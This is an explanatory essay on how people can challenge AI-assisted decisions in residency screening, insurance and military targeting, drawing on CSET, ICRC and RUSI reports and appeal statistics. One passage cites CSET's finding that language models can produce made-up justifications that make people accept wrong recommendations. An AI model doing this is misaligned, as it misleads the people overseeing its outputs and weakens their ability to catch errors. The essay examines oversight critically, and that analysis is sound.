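Chad Markey, a US medical student, applied for a residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, and received rejections while similar classmates got interviews. His application mentioned a leave of absence for "personal reasons", which he had spent in treatment for a life-threatening illness. He suspected that Thalamus Cortex, an AI tool hospitals use to review applicants, had counted the leave against him.

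According to the employment-law blog Labor Days, which draws on a report in *WIRED*, Markey then requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law, and asked what had happened but got no answers. He used two AI coding assistants to reconstruct the tool from the company's patents, and ran 6,000 invented applicants through his version. With this method, a tester can keep the grades the same, change how the file describes a leave of absence, and see whether the score moves. Markey's version scored applicants much higher when the leave was described in precise medical terms than when it was attributed to "personal reasons".

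The company denies that its AI scored or ranked Markey's application, but it does use AI to make grades from different medical schools comparable. Doctors at a national meeting had seen applicants' grades change on the screen. The chief executive attributed this to a display fault that occurred when users clicked too quickly.

Markey's test was ingenious, but it can't show which account is right. He tested his own reconstruction, based on a patent, and a patent describes what a company might build, which can differ a good deal from the product hospitals use. If the company's account is correct, a real penalty in the reconstruction wouldn't help explain why hospitals rejected him. Even if the tool lowered his score, he would have to show that the people reading his application relied on it.

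What-if access to the real tool would have settled the first of these questions in minutes. The company could have run his application twice, once with "personal reasons" and once with the name of his illness, and given him both results. A record of what the tool showed each hospital on screen would have helped with the second. Without either, an applicant has to know how to program, and even then can only find grounds for suspicion, which the company can dismiss.

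### What decision-subjects need

Few people can do what Markey did, and people who object usually need more than information. The people Yurrita Semperena interviewed about illegal holiday rentals relied on others to challenge decisions. They also wanted to work out with officials what had happened, and they saw responsibility as spread over several people and organisations. A letter that gives a score, its main factors and an address for complaints meets very few of these needs. A flat owner wrongly flagged by the system may need an official who can explain which records raised suspicion, and perhaps a housing adviser who has seen the same mistake before.

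Yurrita Semperena's follow-up study, which combined interviews with a large survey, helps explain why human oversight had not made decisions seem fairer in the earlier experiment. People's view of human involvement depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used, where the data came from, and whether the decision-makers seemed competent, well-meaning and honest. If a bank tells a borrower only that "a member of staff reviewed your application", it leaves out most of the information she would use to judge that review.

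Yurrita Semperena therefore recommends defining human involvement more broadly than one person approving the final result. People also choose the data, set the threshold and handle complaints, and an organisation could say who does each. The earlier experiment also suggests that ordinary appeal procedures need rethinking for AI, since a reviewer used to reconsidering one official's judgement may not know how to look for a fault in a model.

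Fairness ratings and the insurance figures can't show whether better explanations or more support would correct more mistakes. An insurer or a bank could find out by offering a case worker to a random half of the people it refuses, then having independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from both groups. If the help worked, fewer wrong refusals would remain in the group offered it. Comparing reversal rates alone wouldn't be enough, because persuasive case workers might also get correct refusals overturned.

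### When only the overseer can object

Armed forces use decision support systems to identify targets, estimate harm to civilians and propose plans. The people affected get no notice and can't appeal. A man whom a system has mistaken for a fighter may be the only person who knows where he was driving and why, just as only the borrower knew about her single missed payment. He can't tell anyone before the attack, so the commander who receives the recommendation, or someone on their staff, has to raise any objection for him.

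In an April 2025 report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can use well-tested equations to calculate where a shell will land, but it has no comparable model of what an enemy commander will do. It also has relatively little data about war to learn from, and some of that data is deliberately false because armies try to deceive each other. CSET calls part of this uncertainty irreducible, so more computing power won't remove it.

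Systems also fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, and an enemy has good reason to create such conditions. According to CSET, language models can also produce made-up justifications and make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

The other difficulty is having enough time to challenge a decision. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Arthur Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut the time needed to search for and analyse a target from hours to minutes, and in other cases from minutes to seconds. In its observations on his report, included in the same publication, the ICRC warns that haste can endanger civilians by leaving no time to compare different sources. Armies already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

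The ICRC also worries about software that merges several steps of analysis into one output, leaving the person at the end able only to approve or reject a finished plan. Suppose a target used to pass through four analysts, each of whom caught 30% of the errors that reached them. About 24% of errors would get past all four (0.7⁴). If software does all four steps and one person checks the result equally well, 70% get past. The software would have to make about a third as many errors as the analysts did for the outcome to be no worse. It might do so, but an army couldn't tell by measuring only the time saved.

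The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge AI outputs, check them against another source, and have enough time to think, so that they can exercise real judgement. It holds that people must make the decisions that the law of war requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Laboratory evidence on overreliance gives reason to doubt that a person who merely approves outputs will make these decisions well.

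In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that closer oversight of the technology won't prevent misuse, and that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate response. They say soldiers have to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, as well as the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest of these to get right and arguably the most important, because armies still have command structures much like those of the nineteenth century.

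Balis and O'Neill want armies to adopt AI effectively, while the ICRC is mainly concerned with protecting civilians. Both conclude that commanders must be able to challenge a system, and that a better explanation on the screen won't be enough. A junior officer who sees that a target looks wrong may say nothing if her unit treats hesitation as failure.

### Advice that commanders can't follow

A commander who rejects everything he can't understand may also lose battles. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that he should sometimes act on such advice. Their argument goes as follows:

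1. Advanced systems will devise strategies that are better than people's in some complex situations.
2. The more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for people to see why it is good.
3. A system can offer a plausible explanation, but nobody will be able to verify it in the time available.
4. Commanders will therefore have to act on some advice they don't understand, or risk defeat by an enemy who does.

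Hill and Blair's historical model is the American Civil War general Ulysses S. Grant, who in 1863 decided to march his army deep into enemy territory without protected supply lines and attack Vicksburg from behind. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought this reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair also cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as decisive.

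The first two premises are believable for games, where a program can practise millions of times under fixed rules and always learns who won. War offers no such practice or feedback, judging by CSET's points about scarce and misleading data. The Vicksburg example also has a selection problem, because people remember the reckless plan that worked. Sherman also knew Grant and had reason to trust him, which gave him an advantage over a commander with a machine.

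A commander can't treat a plan's strangeness alone as evidence that it is brilliant, because bad plans are often hard to understand too. He would want to know how often the system's strange plans have worked, but he will rarely have enough cases to tell. Suppose 8 of a system's 10 strange plans succeed in exercises, while his staff's plans succeed 60% of the time. A system no better than the staff would still have at least 8 successes in 10 about one time in six.

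Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed systems work on the same problem, so that commanders don't have to trust a recommendation blindly. Artillery crews use a similar check, firing only when separate calculations agree. The commander receives a recommendation if the systems agree, and people investigate if the systems disagree.

Checking whether several systems agree is a useful safeguard that doesn't require anyone to understand them, but its strength depends on how independent they are. Suppose three systems each recommend a bad attack 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together once in 1,000 cases. But if all three rely on the same intelligence source, and errors in that source lead all three to recommend a bad attack 5% of the time, they are wrong together in at least 50 cases in 1,000. Similarly, two loan formulas can agree about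 an applicant because both use the same incorrect file.

The safeguard may also work worst for the plans Hill and Blair care about most, because several systems are more likely to agree on a conventional plan than on an original one. They might well disagree about a plan like Grant's, which would then go back to a commander who, by assumption, can't tell whether it is brilliant.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that tested reliability is a poor way to judge AI-generated military plans. If a system labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, someone can in principle check, and developers can correct the model if it was wrong. But nobody can verify a forecast of the enemy's intentions in advance, and even the outcome may not show whether a plan based on it was good. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data.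 Pfaff also cites the worry that very reliable systems can be the most dangerous, because people stop watching them.

Pfaff would have commanders ask whether people and software together notice what matters, propose sensible explanations and revise them when events contradict them, instead of asking whether the model is accurate. These qualities reasonably describe a good headquarters, but they are hard to measure and don't show a commander whether to approve the plan in front of him. For that decision, he can at least consider how bad the result would be if the system were wrong. It is safer to trust the system on a strange supply route that he can abandon the next day than on an attack on a building that may have families inside.

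### Conditions for an effective challenge

The same few conditions matter in nearly all these cases, and the most basic is notice. In a 2023 survey of insured Americans that KFF describes, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% knew of this right. After losing an appeal, they took it to an outside reviewer only about 4% of the time. People are told even less often that software was involved, which is why Markey had to guess.

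A challenge also has to come early enough to change the outcome. A patient who wins an appeal after leaving the nursing facility can get her bill paid, but she has still missed the therapy. In military targeting, any objection has to be raised before the attack, within the time available to the commander.

Someone also has to record what the system recommended, what the decision-maker could see, and what they did about it. CSET wants military units to document both system flaws and user mistakes. If Pfaff is right that good plans can fail, these records should also show what the commander knew at the time, so that investigators don't judge only by results. For insurance, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommends that the government regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and any contractor involved, to find patterns that no single patient could see.

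The reviewer needs authority and some independence from the first decision. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and marketplace plans have no such automatic review. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may look more carefully at an appeal when they know an outsider will see it next.

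The insurer Centene fits this explanation because it reversed more than 90% of such refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in the marketplace. UnitedHealth fits less well because it reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic outside review. The patients and treatments also differ between the programmes, so the figures support the explanation but don't prove it.

Most people need help to challenge a decision. Doctors can appeal for their patients, the Houston teachers had a union, and CSET proposes that military units appoint an officer to whom soldiers can report problems with AI. AI may also make help cheaper, and KFF expects it to assist patients and doctors with appeals. More appeals would put pressure on reviewers. If people had appealed half of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, insurers would have received about two million appeals instead of roughly 470,000, and the same number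 of reviewers would have had less than a quarter of the time for each one.
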